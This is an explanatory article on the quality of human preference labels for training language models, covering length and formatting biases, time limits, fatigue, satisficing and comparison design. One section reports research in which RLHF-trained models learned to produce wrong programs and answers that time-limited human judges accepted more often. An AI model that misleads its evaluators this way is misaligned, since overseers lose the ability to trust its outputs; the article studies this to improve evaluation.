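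The same annotators favoured responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favoured long ones, but DPO hardly changed how often either model used formatting. The bias still showed in the scores that DPO assigns to responses, which predicted the annotators' choices better when only one of the two responses had formatting. Counting a feature in the trained model's output can therefore miss a bias the model has learned.

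Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can be used to estimate how much more one annotator favours an attribute than another does, but not how much they all favour it. If every annotator prefers signed letters, the labels look the same whether signatures make the letters better or the annotators share an irrelevant taste. The paper's correction for bias therefore requires the developer to name the attribute and decide how common it should be.

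### Random and directional votes on a leaderboard

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, compared random and directional errors in 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed chatbots. The site ranks chatbots by their scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes. The researchers treated the published votes as honest and calculated how the ranks of three chatbots would change if some of the votes had been bad.

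When 10% of the votes were random, the ranking changed in no consistent direction. One of the three chatbots rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. When 10% were instead cast to promote one of the chatbots, that chatbot rose at least four places, and this was true for all three.

The three chatbots together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so each had relatively few votes and random votes could easily move it five places. A rank can also change by several places when many chatbots have nearly equal scores. In a preference dataset, the comparable danger is in topics with few labels, where there are few others to dilute the careless or strategic ones.

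Zhao and colleagues also measured how much careful people agree. They recruited four computer science students who were committed to the task, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students compared chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, for each quality and each of four pairs of chatbots. The highest of the 20 values was 27, and five were negative.

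Four students are a small sample, and many questions people ask chatbots have clearer answers. Still, deleting minority labels would work especially badly on open-ended questions if annotators honestly disagree this much. Someone who wanted to steer a model could also cast dishonest votes only on such questions, where almost any choice looks like an honest opinion.

### Mistakes that survive a quick check

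A shortcut that annotators share may do more harm than making the model's answers longer or more heavily formatted. If annotators approve any answer that passes a quick check, training could favour mistakes that the check misses.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems. They then paid people to judge whether answers from before and after training were correct. The judges had three minutes for each question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

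Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes closest to a case where annotators share a shortcut. In a pilot, people had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, judges approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote.

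On the questions about stories, judges accepted 46.7% of the language model's wrong answers before it was trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and 70.2% afterwards. When the reward model was built from the judgments of people who had no time limit, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The study limited the judges' time in the final test, but the labels behind these rewards were made without time limits. It therefore doesn't show that hurried labels cause a model to mislead people, and its result suggests that a model can learn to do so from unhurried labels.

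The story experiments also had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't tell whether it was right. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer anyway.

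Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. Chandna and colleagues say the original team defended the missing information as realistic, because people who judge long documents don't see everything either.

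Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, so the programming result is weaker than it first appeared. It is still the better evidence that training on a shortcut produces work that fools people who use the same shortcut. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general idea that a model trained on human approval has an incentive to mislead.

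The corrected experiment suggests that the danger is greatest when answers can't be checked against the source. A reward model that could check answers against the story made the trained model more accurate, while one that couldn't could score them only on plausibility. Annotators who have three minutes for a long document may be in much the same position as the reward model without the story. Their labels can be consistent and sincere and still train the model to give answers that sound right but may be wrong.

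## Setting the pace: time limits, speed and fatigue

Developers and data firms decide how long an annotator may spend on each comparison, and they can limit the length of working sessions. With a shorter time limit per comparison, they get more labels for the same money, but each label is less reliable. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly accuracy falls as annotators speed up.

### The price of a faster decision

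Psychologists describe this tradeoff with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero. While the annotator weighs two responses, it drifts towards the better one at an average rate v, and noise of size s knocks it back and forth. The annotator picks the better response if the tally reaches a threshold a, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. The more cautious the annotator, the higher the threshold. Two formulas follow:

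P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With v, s and a all equal to 1, the annotator is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the threshold lowers accuracy to 73% and the average time to 0.23 units, so a hurried annotator can make three decisions in the time a careful one takes to make one.

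A developer might therefore give each pair to three hurried annotators and take the majority vote. The majority is right 82% of the time and the three take 0.69 units of time in total, which is slightly less time than one careful annotator needs, but the result is less accurate. Adding hurried annotators until one response leads by two votes brings accuracy back to 88%, but takes 3.3 annotators and 0.76 units of time on average, exactly as long as the careful annotator needed. In this model, hurrying annotators can't save time without reducing accuracy.

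In practice, using three hurried annotators instead of one careful one is usually less efficient, because every annotator has to read the text before weighing it. Suppose the tenant's agreement and the two responses take four minutes to read, and one unit of decision time is five minutes. The careful annotator needs just under eight minutes in total, while the three hurried ones need more than fifteen between them. Three opinions are useful when people honestly disagree, which is a reason to hire more annotators but not to rush them.

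The threshold also connects hurry to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the drift rate is the difference between the two responses' scores, r₁ − r₂, the probability of choosing response 1 becomes

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2a/s²)(r₁ − r₂)))

The multiplier 2a/s² corresponds to θ in the effort model. With s = 1, a threshold a of 0.5 gives θ = 1 and a threshold of 1 gives θ = 2. Annotators who halve their thresholds therefore halve every score gap the developer estimates from their labels.

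Decision times can help us distinguish hurry from tiredness, which we cannot do from the labels alone. In this table, the tired annotator is assumed to get half as much evidence from each minute of attention.

| Annotator and pair | v | a | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary pair | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried, ordinary pair | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Tired, ordinary pair | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
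| Careful, easy pair | 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The tired annotator makes as many mistakes as the hurried one but takes four times as long. When accuracy falls, the time limit is a likely cause if annotators are speeding up, but they may need a rest if they are slowing down.

The model can understate the harm of hurrying because it assumes that the evidence points towards the better response on average. That may not be true for annotators who skip the ends of long answers, as those in de Langis and colleagues' study often did, and extra votes don't cancel the resulting errors.

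### Fast labels and easy pairs

A developer who deletes the fastest labels will also lose some of the best ones, because careful annotators can be quick on easy pairs. In the table, the careful annotator averages 0.33 units on an easy pair, close to the hurried annotator's 0.23 on an ordinary one, and individual times vary widely. It is safer to compare annotators on the same pairs. Someone who is much faster than everyone else even on close pairs is probably hurrying, or possibly pasting the pair into an AI system.

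Choices reveal little about strong preferences, so some researchers also treat speed as information about the preference. At a threshold of 1, a careful annotator picks the better response 98.2% of the time when the score gap is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3. A developer would need hundreds of labels to tell those two gaps apart from choices alone. The average decision times, 0.48 and 0.33, are much easier to distinguish.

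*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines choices and decision times by dividing the average choice, scored 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, by the average decision time. If the diffusion model holds and s = 1, this ratio equals the score gap divided by the threshold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant, then simulated a system that asks them a series of comparisons and must name their favourite option when a time budget runs out. The system made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices, and it did about as well when it could not separate the time spent taking in the question from the time spent deciding.

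*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to neural-network reward models. Its training method first roughly estimates the scores and the expected decision times, then corrects for errors in both, so a small error in the estimated times has only a very small effect on the final scores. In a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images, the method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone. But the researchers simulated both the choices and the times with the diffusion model of decision-making, so the test shows only that the method works if people behave as that model assumes, and they may not.

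Differences between annotators could also distort the estimates from such a method. On a pair with a score gap of 1, the careful annotator's ratio is 0.76/0.76, or 1. The hurried annotator's average choice is 0.46 and average time is 0.23, so the ratio is 2 and the preference looks twice as strong as it is. Someone who clicks at random without reading distorts the estimate less, because their choices average zero and take almost no time, so they barely change either total. Someone who leaves the page open over lunch adds a lot of time, which makes everyone's preference look weaker. Sawarni and colleagues describe a version that caps how much any one decision time can count.

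Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that reliable decision times may be hard to collect on crowd platforms, where attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable ones. For now, decision times are more useful to developers as a clue about which annotators and time limits to investigate than as training data.

### What annotators say about their time limits

Annotators' accounts suggest that many time limits are too short for the reading involved. In a survey by TechEquity and the union AWU-CWA, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. The organizers recruited the 160 respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the figures may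 be too high for the industry as a whole.

In the interviews, annotators describe losing pay when they exceed a time limit. One annotator at Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the site's rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Taking ten minutes still earned only five minutes' pay. A former Outlier annotator recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. On other projects there, a task expired after an hour and the annotator got nothing for it. An annotator who is still undecided after 55 minutes therefore has a strong incentive to submit an answer, regardless of its quality.

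A single time limit for all items rushes annotators most on the hardest ones. In the diffusion model, with a threshold of 1, a careful annotator needs three times as long for a pair of equally good responses as for a pair with a score gap of 3. The average decision time is also a poor limit because many careful decisions take longer. When annotators skip the long items, those items end up with whoever is most willing to rush.

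Press reports and personal accounts from 2025 and 2026 are similar. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's interviews with people who rate answers from Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. After six months in the job, one rater saw her limit drop from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contains two such responses, reading them takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed. Since reading time stays roughly the same, halving the limit would have cut the time for checking facts and judging by more than half, from 26 minutes to 11.

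Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a job matching images and reviewing AI output, in which software measured performance by speed and reassigned a task if the annotator exceeded the time limit. Salomons had previously supervised staff in a government job, where they could delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug. Salomons calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

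These accounts come from only a few people and don't measure label quality, but they do show that some projects penalise careful reading. The data firm often sets the timer, so a developer who buys labels through an intermediary may not know about the penalty and should ask what happens to annotators who exceed the time limit.

### The evidence on fatigue

The evidence that people label worse after hours of reading is surprisingly weak. The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline. It analysed about nine million annotations of images, collected over three to nine months on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform. For people who had completed at least 100 tasks, it compared accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions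 and answers about them, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers.

The checkers also became faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. In terms of the diffusion model, they must have got better at extracting evidence, because lowering their thresholds would have reduced their accuracy, which stayed steady. An annotator's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

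Some annotators drifted towards generic sentences that were true of almost any image, a decline that accuracy did not reflect. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the annotators describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, as satisficing in this way.

A shorter study also gives evidence against fatigue. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined whether one item affects the label given to the next. In one dataset, people scored machine translations in batches of 100, and they gave lower scores to translations that followed a bad one than to those that followed a good one. Among reliable annotators, this effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last. Mathur and colleagues think these annotators were still learning to use the scale at the start. Among annotators who failed the quality checks, the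 effect was much stronger throughout and peaked in the last third.

Yet there is good evidence of fatigue in other kinds of work. Hata and colleagues cite research on US Air Force crews, whose thinking and physical condition deteriorated over long mandatory shifts. Annotators on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, could stop whenever they liked. They also had up to two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes, so they could take a break partway through without penalty.

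Hata and colleagues' way of measuring change would also miss fatigue that goes away overnight. If an annotator's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% during each of ten long sessions, the first and last sessions would both average 90%, and comparing them would show no change. The study also left out people who did fewer than 100 tasks. They made up about three quarters of those describing images, and some may have quit because the work tired them.

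Both studies could therefore be right about short tasks that people can leave freely and still be weak evidence about someone who reads long answers all evening. Some people who are paid to annotate chats have strong reasons not to stop. In the article that 凤凰网 republished, a contractor called Katya joined her first project for the data firm Mercor, but it was paused two days later and then cancelled. When the firm offered her another at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, she rated chatbot conversations until she could no longer stay awake. An annotator on Mechanical Turk told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they left the computer on and started work at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared.

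A developer can test for fatigue by placing gold questions at random points in each session and comparing accuracy in, say, the first and fourth hours. The comparison should include only annotators who worked all four hours, because otherwise the tired ones may have left before the fourth. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes roughly 700 answers from each hour, which 70 annotators could provide by answering ten gold questions an hour.

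Whether breaks improve labels is similarly uncertain. The New Daily's *micro breaks still a mystery* (2022) reports that a review of 22 studies linked breaks of up to ten minutes with more energy and less fatigue, which don't necessarily lead to better judgments.

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, came closer to testing this. They gave people on Mechanical Turk at least an hour's worth of tasks and interrupted some of them with a comic or a small gambling game. When rating Wikipedia articles, people with breaks stayed much longer. The estimates imply that they did about three times as many tasks with the game and more than four times as many with the comic. On a quick image task, people given the game left sooner and did fewer than half as many tasks as those without breaks. Accuracy was slightly higher with breaks, but the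 difference was not statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A pleasant break can also lengthen a session, which may suit the developer but leaves the annotator more tired.

### Choosing limits, breaks and item order

The case against tight time limits is stronger than the case against long sessions, so a developer with money for only one change should relax the limits. Timing careful annotators in a pilot helps set a realistic limit. It should increase with the length of the text and give nearly all of them enough time to finish. The cost depends on how annotators are paid. Those who earn a fixed sum per item have little reason to work slowly, and those in Hata and colleagues' study became faster despite having far more time than they needed. With hourly pay, a generous limit can become expensive, and the developer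 has to check for idle time.

A time floor blocks the submit button for a set period, so annotators can't submit before they could have read anything. Hata and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making questions appear more slowly helps prevent satisficing. But a floor also delays careful annotators who decide quickly. If a careful annotator could judge 300 of 1,000 pairs in one minute each and the floor is three minutes, the developer pays for ten wasted hours, or $500 at $50 an hour. Annotators can also look at their phones during the wait, and the developer can then no longer tell from response times that they didn't read. A low floor, set at the fastest plausible reading time, avoids most of this waste and still stops instant clicking.

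Session caps are harder to justify without evidence of fatigue in the project itself. Suppose a project needs 8,000 hours of work in ten days. It can hire 100 people for eight hours a day or, with a four-hour cap, 200 people. At $350 each for onboarding, the amount the Spinoff writer received, the extra 100 people would add $35,000, or about 9%, to the $400,000 in wages. The number of labels a developer needs is proportional to 1/η², where η is the average effort level, so the cap would pay for itself if it raised η from 0.86 to 0.90. Such a gain is plausible when people would otherwise do difficult reading for eight hours a day, but unlikely when they already work an hour at a time.

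A cap costs the annotators more, because it halves their income from the project. Many would make up the hours elsewhere, where the developer can't see them. More than half of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had at least one other job. Telling people in advance how long a project will last might do more for someone like Katya, who worked late because she feared the job would disappear.

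Five minutes of paid rest per hour takes about 8% of the paid time, so breaks have to improve effort by about as much as the cap does. They work only if the task timer stops. Annotators should probably choose when to take them, because an interruption halfway through a long comparison may force them to reread it. But people are poor judges of how much rest they need, according to research that Hata and colleagues cite, so a reminder after an hour or two is a reasonable compromise.

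Randomizing item order is the easiest of these measures. When all annotators see the items in the same order, the carry-over that Mathur and colleagues found biases their scores in the same way. The score gap between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one was 0.18 standard deviations with one annotator per item, and still 0.12 after averaging 15. Giving each annotator a separate random order turns this bias into noise that averages out across annotators.

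Preference labels may suffer less from a drifting scale, since the annotator compares two responses directly. But Mathur and colleagues also found carry-over in a two-answer task, where annotators decided which of two events happened first. Reliable annotators tended to avoid repeating their last answer. The estimate implies that they would switch answers 57% of the time on an evenly balanced item. Someone who has just chosen several responses on the left may likewise lean towards the right, so the developer should also randomise which response appears on which side.

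Giving each annotator a different order can make them look less consistent with each other. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where each annotator scored texts in a different random order, one noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. Some of the disagreement in that dataset may therefore come from the order rather than the annotators' views. A developer who dismisses annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues should allow for this. Shuffling also adds reading time when several pairs concern the same document. If the tenant's rental agreement appears in five comparisons, an annotator who meets them hours apart has to read it five times, so it makes sense to keep those five together and shuffle the groups.

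## Designing comparisons for annotators who settle for a good-enough answer

Annotators with plenty of time may still not use it. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies how people answer surveys, explained why in 1991. Answering well takes four steps: understanding the question, gathering the relevant information, combining it into a judgement, and matching it to one of the available answers. People who satisfice cut these steps short once they have an acceptable answer. They do this more when the steps are hard and less when they are able and motivated.

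Comparing two long responses is hard at every step. An annotator judging the answers to the tenant must decide what "helpful" means, find the relevant facts in a rental agreement and two responses, weigh brevity against thoroughness, and express the result as a single click.

Satisficing has a weak and a strong form. A weak satisficer goes through all four steps superficially, perhaps by reading the opening of each response and noticing that one covers more. A strong satisficer skips gathering and combining information and clicks on whatever looks defensible. Weak satisficers' labels still carry some information about quality, but they also reflect whatever caught the annotator's eye, so a better-designed task can improve them. A strong satisficer will probably ignore the improvements, so the developer has to rely on checks and pay.

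Survey researchers have long lists of satisficing habits, and several have a counterpart in preference labelling.

| Habit in surveys | Same habit in a comparison | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing the response read first | It was better |
| Giving the same answer throughout | Marking "slightly better" on item after item | Most of the pairs are close |
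| Choosing the middle of the scale | Marking a tie | The responses are equally good |
| Answering "don't know" | Marking "cannot judge" | The annotator lacks the expertise |

Defaulting to the left response is the easiest habit to test for, because randomising which response appears on the left rules out the possibility that the left responses were simply better. An annotator who defaults to the left on 30% of items and judges the rest will choose the left response about 65% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, an annotator without this habit would exceed 60% only about one time in fifty.

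Repeating a pair with the sides swapped is more informative than repeating it unchanged. An annotator who always clicks on the left looks consistent when the pair is unchanged but contradicts themselves every time it is swapped, whereas one who chooses at random contradicts themselves half the time in both cases.

De Langis and colleagues tracked how 300 annotators read pairs of responses. They randomised which side each response appeared on and found no overall preference for the left or the right. Position therefore probably has little influence on side-by-side comparisons. But an overall test can miss individual habits, because annotators who favour the left cancel out those who favour the right.

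### What annotators read and skip

The average item in that study had 356 words, including the prompt. Annotators kept the mouse on 59% of prompt words and 55% of response words long enough to read them. They didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since people pass quickly over short and predictable words. But they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16).

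That difference has two possible explanations. Annotators may stop reading for a good reason, such as a serious error in the first paragraph, or they may be satisficing, because they already like one response and don't give the other a fair chance. A developer can't tell which from the reading data, but could find out in a pilot by placing the same serious error early in a response for half the annotators and late for the other half. If the response loses fewer votes when the error comes late, annotators are missing it.

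Annotators reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. They seem to have reread more often to confirm a choice than to look for reasons to change it.

Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. The annotators who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. De Langis and colleagues suggest treating repeated rereading as a possible sign of low confidence. Treating it as a sign of low effort would be a mistake, because annotators who keep switching between two responses may be comparing responses of similar quality.

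The share of words that annotators read had no clear relation to agreement, averaging 58% among those who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed. This doesn't show that skipping text is harmless, because three annotators who all skip the last paragraph may well agree with each other and all miss the same error.

These figures may not carry over exactly to ordinary projects. Uncovering blurred text with a mouse is slower than normal reading, and some people who tried the interface complained about it. The study also left out the longest tenth of items, where skipping is probably worse.

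### Cues that stand in for quality

Length and formatting are the best-documented shortcuts that annotators share. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, Ferrara and colleagues found that a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Responses with Markdown formatting beat those without it almost exactly as often.

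Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of this is a shortcut. They also tend to have more headings, so the two figures probably count some of the same choices twice. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated a length bonus while also training a model to explain the same labels, they got a bonus of between 0.69 and 0.81. With a bonus that size, the longer of two otherwise equal responses still wins about two thirds of the time.

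A developer can test for a shortcut more directly by editing responses. One group of annotators sees the original pair, and another sees the same pair with a paragraph of repetition added to one response. If the padded response wins more often than the original did, annotators are favoring length. The same test works for headings and for a confident tone, which is a plausible shortcut but harder to measure than length. To test tone, an editor can remove the hedges from a response without changing its facts.

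Since extra votes don't cancel a shared shortcut and training can amplify it, it is worth preventing at the point where annotators choose.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Even the same annotator may respond to different cues on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public datasets by examining whether each person agreed with themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people from Prolific scored how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study how people with different values disagree.

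Software found pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret because the software matched prompts, and two matching prompts can have different replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different scores because one reply was better, which is what the developer wants.

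The 15-point cut-off is also fairly low. It is close to one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores, and someone moving a slider can easily drift that far without changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a stricter test on a wider set of pairs, requiring a difference of at least twice the annotator's standard deviation. The rate fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms, which suggests that much of the inconsistency was small, though some large differences remained.

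The clearest cases are in PRISM, where 44 times an annotator scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause:

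- In 25 cases, they thought the annotator had no opinion to report. The greeting is an example.
- In 14, the annotator seemed to form a judgement on the spot and to weigh different considerations each time. The answer about Kanye West could look balanced or evasive.
- In four, the annotator seemed confused or inattentive. One gave a score of 47, and on another occasion 1, to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
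- In one, the annotator seemed to hold a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These numbers don't measure how common each cause is in preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases where annotators repeated their earlier score are missing. They also inferred the causes partly from the subject matter. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the no-opinion group, but one of their criteria for that group was that there was nothing to have an opinion about.

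### The disputed 18.6%

Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts changed when they removed the inconsistent annotators. Judging by the details in their appendix, this figure is probably too high.

One analysis first sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator, it divided the variance of their scores within a theme by the variance of their scores on randomly chosen prompts. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent. The analysis then repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50.

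Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add the two comparisons. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, and a verdict near the cut-off changes easily when only five people vote.

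The ratio may even penalise careful reading. The prompts in PluriHarms range from benign to clearly harmful, so a close reader could have good reason to give very different scores within a theme. An annotator who gives every prompt about children a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 30 would look extremely consistent, though judging by topic alone is a shortcut. The less consistent half gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, perhaps partly because they noticed which prompts were harmless.

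### Having no opinion and not trying

An annotator with no opinion can look just like one who isn't trying. If the annotator has no opinion, the problem is the item, and the developer should change or drop it. But an annotator who isn't trying needs a reason to work harder.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency they found. They say the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, but they give no figures. They also point out that it varies with the content and wording of the prompt. That alone doesn't rule out low effort, because satisficing also varies with content, increasing on harder questions.

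Their results do rule out one simple form of inattention, in which some annotators click at random throughout. One researcher judged that three pairs of PluriHarms prompts each made the same request in different words. Only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The share was 24% for two requests for help in running a nuclear reactor dangerously, which one annotator scored 100 and 0. It was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app.

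Two scores picked at random would differ by more than 30 points about 49% of the time. If random clicking were the only cause of such gaps, about 10% of annotators would have clicked randomly on the Goldman Sachs pair and about half on the reactor pair. The annotators for both pairs came from the same group of 100 people, so random clicking can't be a fixed habit of a few of them.

Scores for the reactor pair also shifted in one direction, averaging 80 for one version and 65 for the other. Random clicking would have pulled both averages towards the middle. Either the wording influenced people or the two requests differ in some way that the researcher overlooked. The averages for the app questions were almost equal, at 48 and 49, so annotators who changed their scores moved in both directions. They may have been guessing or had no settled view about a technical subject.

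Three pairs of prompts are too few to estimate how often wording matters. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using similar variations, and two of them (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores.

Three tests can help a developer tell annotators who aren't trying from those who have no opinion on some items. The first is to include pairs with an obvious answer, since annotators who aren't trying will do badly on these too, while the others will do well. The second is to give annotators more time or a bonus for accuracy, which should help those who aren't trying and do little for those without an opinion. The third is to add a "no preference" button, which lets people without an opinion say so, though people in a hurry may also use it.

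### Changing the task

Recruiting different people is unlikely to solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. Changing the task is easier, and even seemingly trivial changes can matter.

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The versions differed in the order of the two questions and in whether they shared a screen. The share of tweets that annotators labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argued in a 2024 position paper that developers should therefore draw on what survey researchers know about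 designing questions.

There is less evidence about which designs work best for preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several of the changes below but tested none of them.

Annotators skip the ends of responses, so shorter responses should leave less to miss. But a developer who collects labels only on short responses learns little about what makes a long one good. For long responses, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking a comprehension question about the later part. The question should concern something that matters to the comparison, such as which clause the answer cites. Otherwise, annotators will search for the detail and learn nothing about the response's quality.

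Because annotators interpret "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate questions about criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Clearer questions make the first of Krosnick's four steps easier, but each extra question adds work. An annotator who faces ten questions about each pair may pick a favourite and mark it as better on all ten. Developers would probably do better to ask about two or three criteria they will use than to give a long list, and to tell annotators which criterion takes priority when they conflict.

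**Ties and "cannot judge".** Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators have a preference, and that 30 of them favour response A and 10 favour response B. If the other 60 must choose and do so at random, A gets about 60 votes and seems only mildly better. If those 60 can click "no preference" instead, the developer sees that A wins 30 to 10 among annotators with a preference, and that most annotators have none.

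Survey respondents use "don't know" to avoid thinking as well as to express honest doubt. Every answer should take about the same amount of work, because annotators in a hurry will pick a "don't know" button that is quicker than choosing, and people with honest doubts will avoid one that requires a long explanation. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I don't know enough to judge" also help, because a pair that gets many answers of the second kind should go to someone with more expertise.

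Asking annotators to write a reason for each choice should make it harder to choose without reading, although they can also choose first and invent a reason afterwards. De Langis and colleagues asked annotators to pick a reason from a short list after each choice. The link between the reasons and whether annotators agreed fell just short of statistical significance, so such lists may add little. Writing a sentence takes more effort and costs more. If it takes a minute, 10,000 labels at $50 an hour cost an extra $8,300. Asking for a written reason on a random tenth of items costs about $830, and annotators still have to be ready to explain every choice. The request should appear only after they have chosen and should not depend on what they chose.

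When the developer knows which attribute annotators use as a shortcut, the most direct remedy is to pair responses that are alike in that attribute. If annotators favour long responses, the developer can generate several responses to each prompt and pair those of similar length. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, an annotator adds a bonus b to the score r of any response with the favoured attribute, in this case length. If only response 1 is long, the annotator compares r₁ + b with r₂. If both are long, they compare r₁ + b with r₂ + b, and the bonus cancels out.

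Matching responses on length alone leaves other shortcuts in place and may make them more important. Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied an existing length correction during training. At its published strength, the correction cut a small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, but the rate of Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%. Matching on formatting as well is therefore safer, as is showing all responses as plain text when annotators aren't meant to judge formatting.

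Matched pairs also contain almost no information about how long an answer should be. The tenant may be better served by three sentences than by a page. A developer who cares about length can keep some unmatched pairs and ask annotators first which answer is more accurate, then which is a better length for the question.

Testing a new design before adopting it is usually cheap. The developer randomly assigns annotators to the old and new versions and compares their judgements of the same pairs. If the longer response wins 73% of the time in the old version, about 520 judgements from each group should be enough to detect a fall to 65%. The pilot needs more judgements if each annotator contributes many of them, since one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A lower win rate for long responses is only an improvement if the new labels are closer to those of careful experts, so the pilot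 should include some pairs that experts have judged without a time limit.

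## Deciding whether annotators see a model's suggestion

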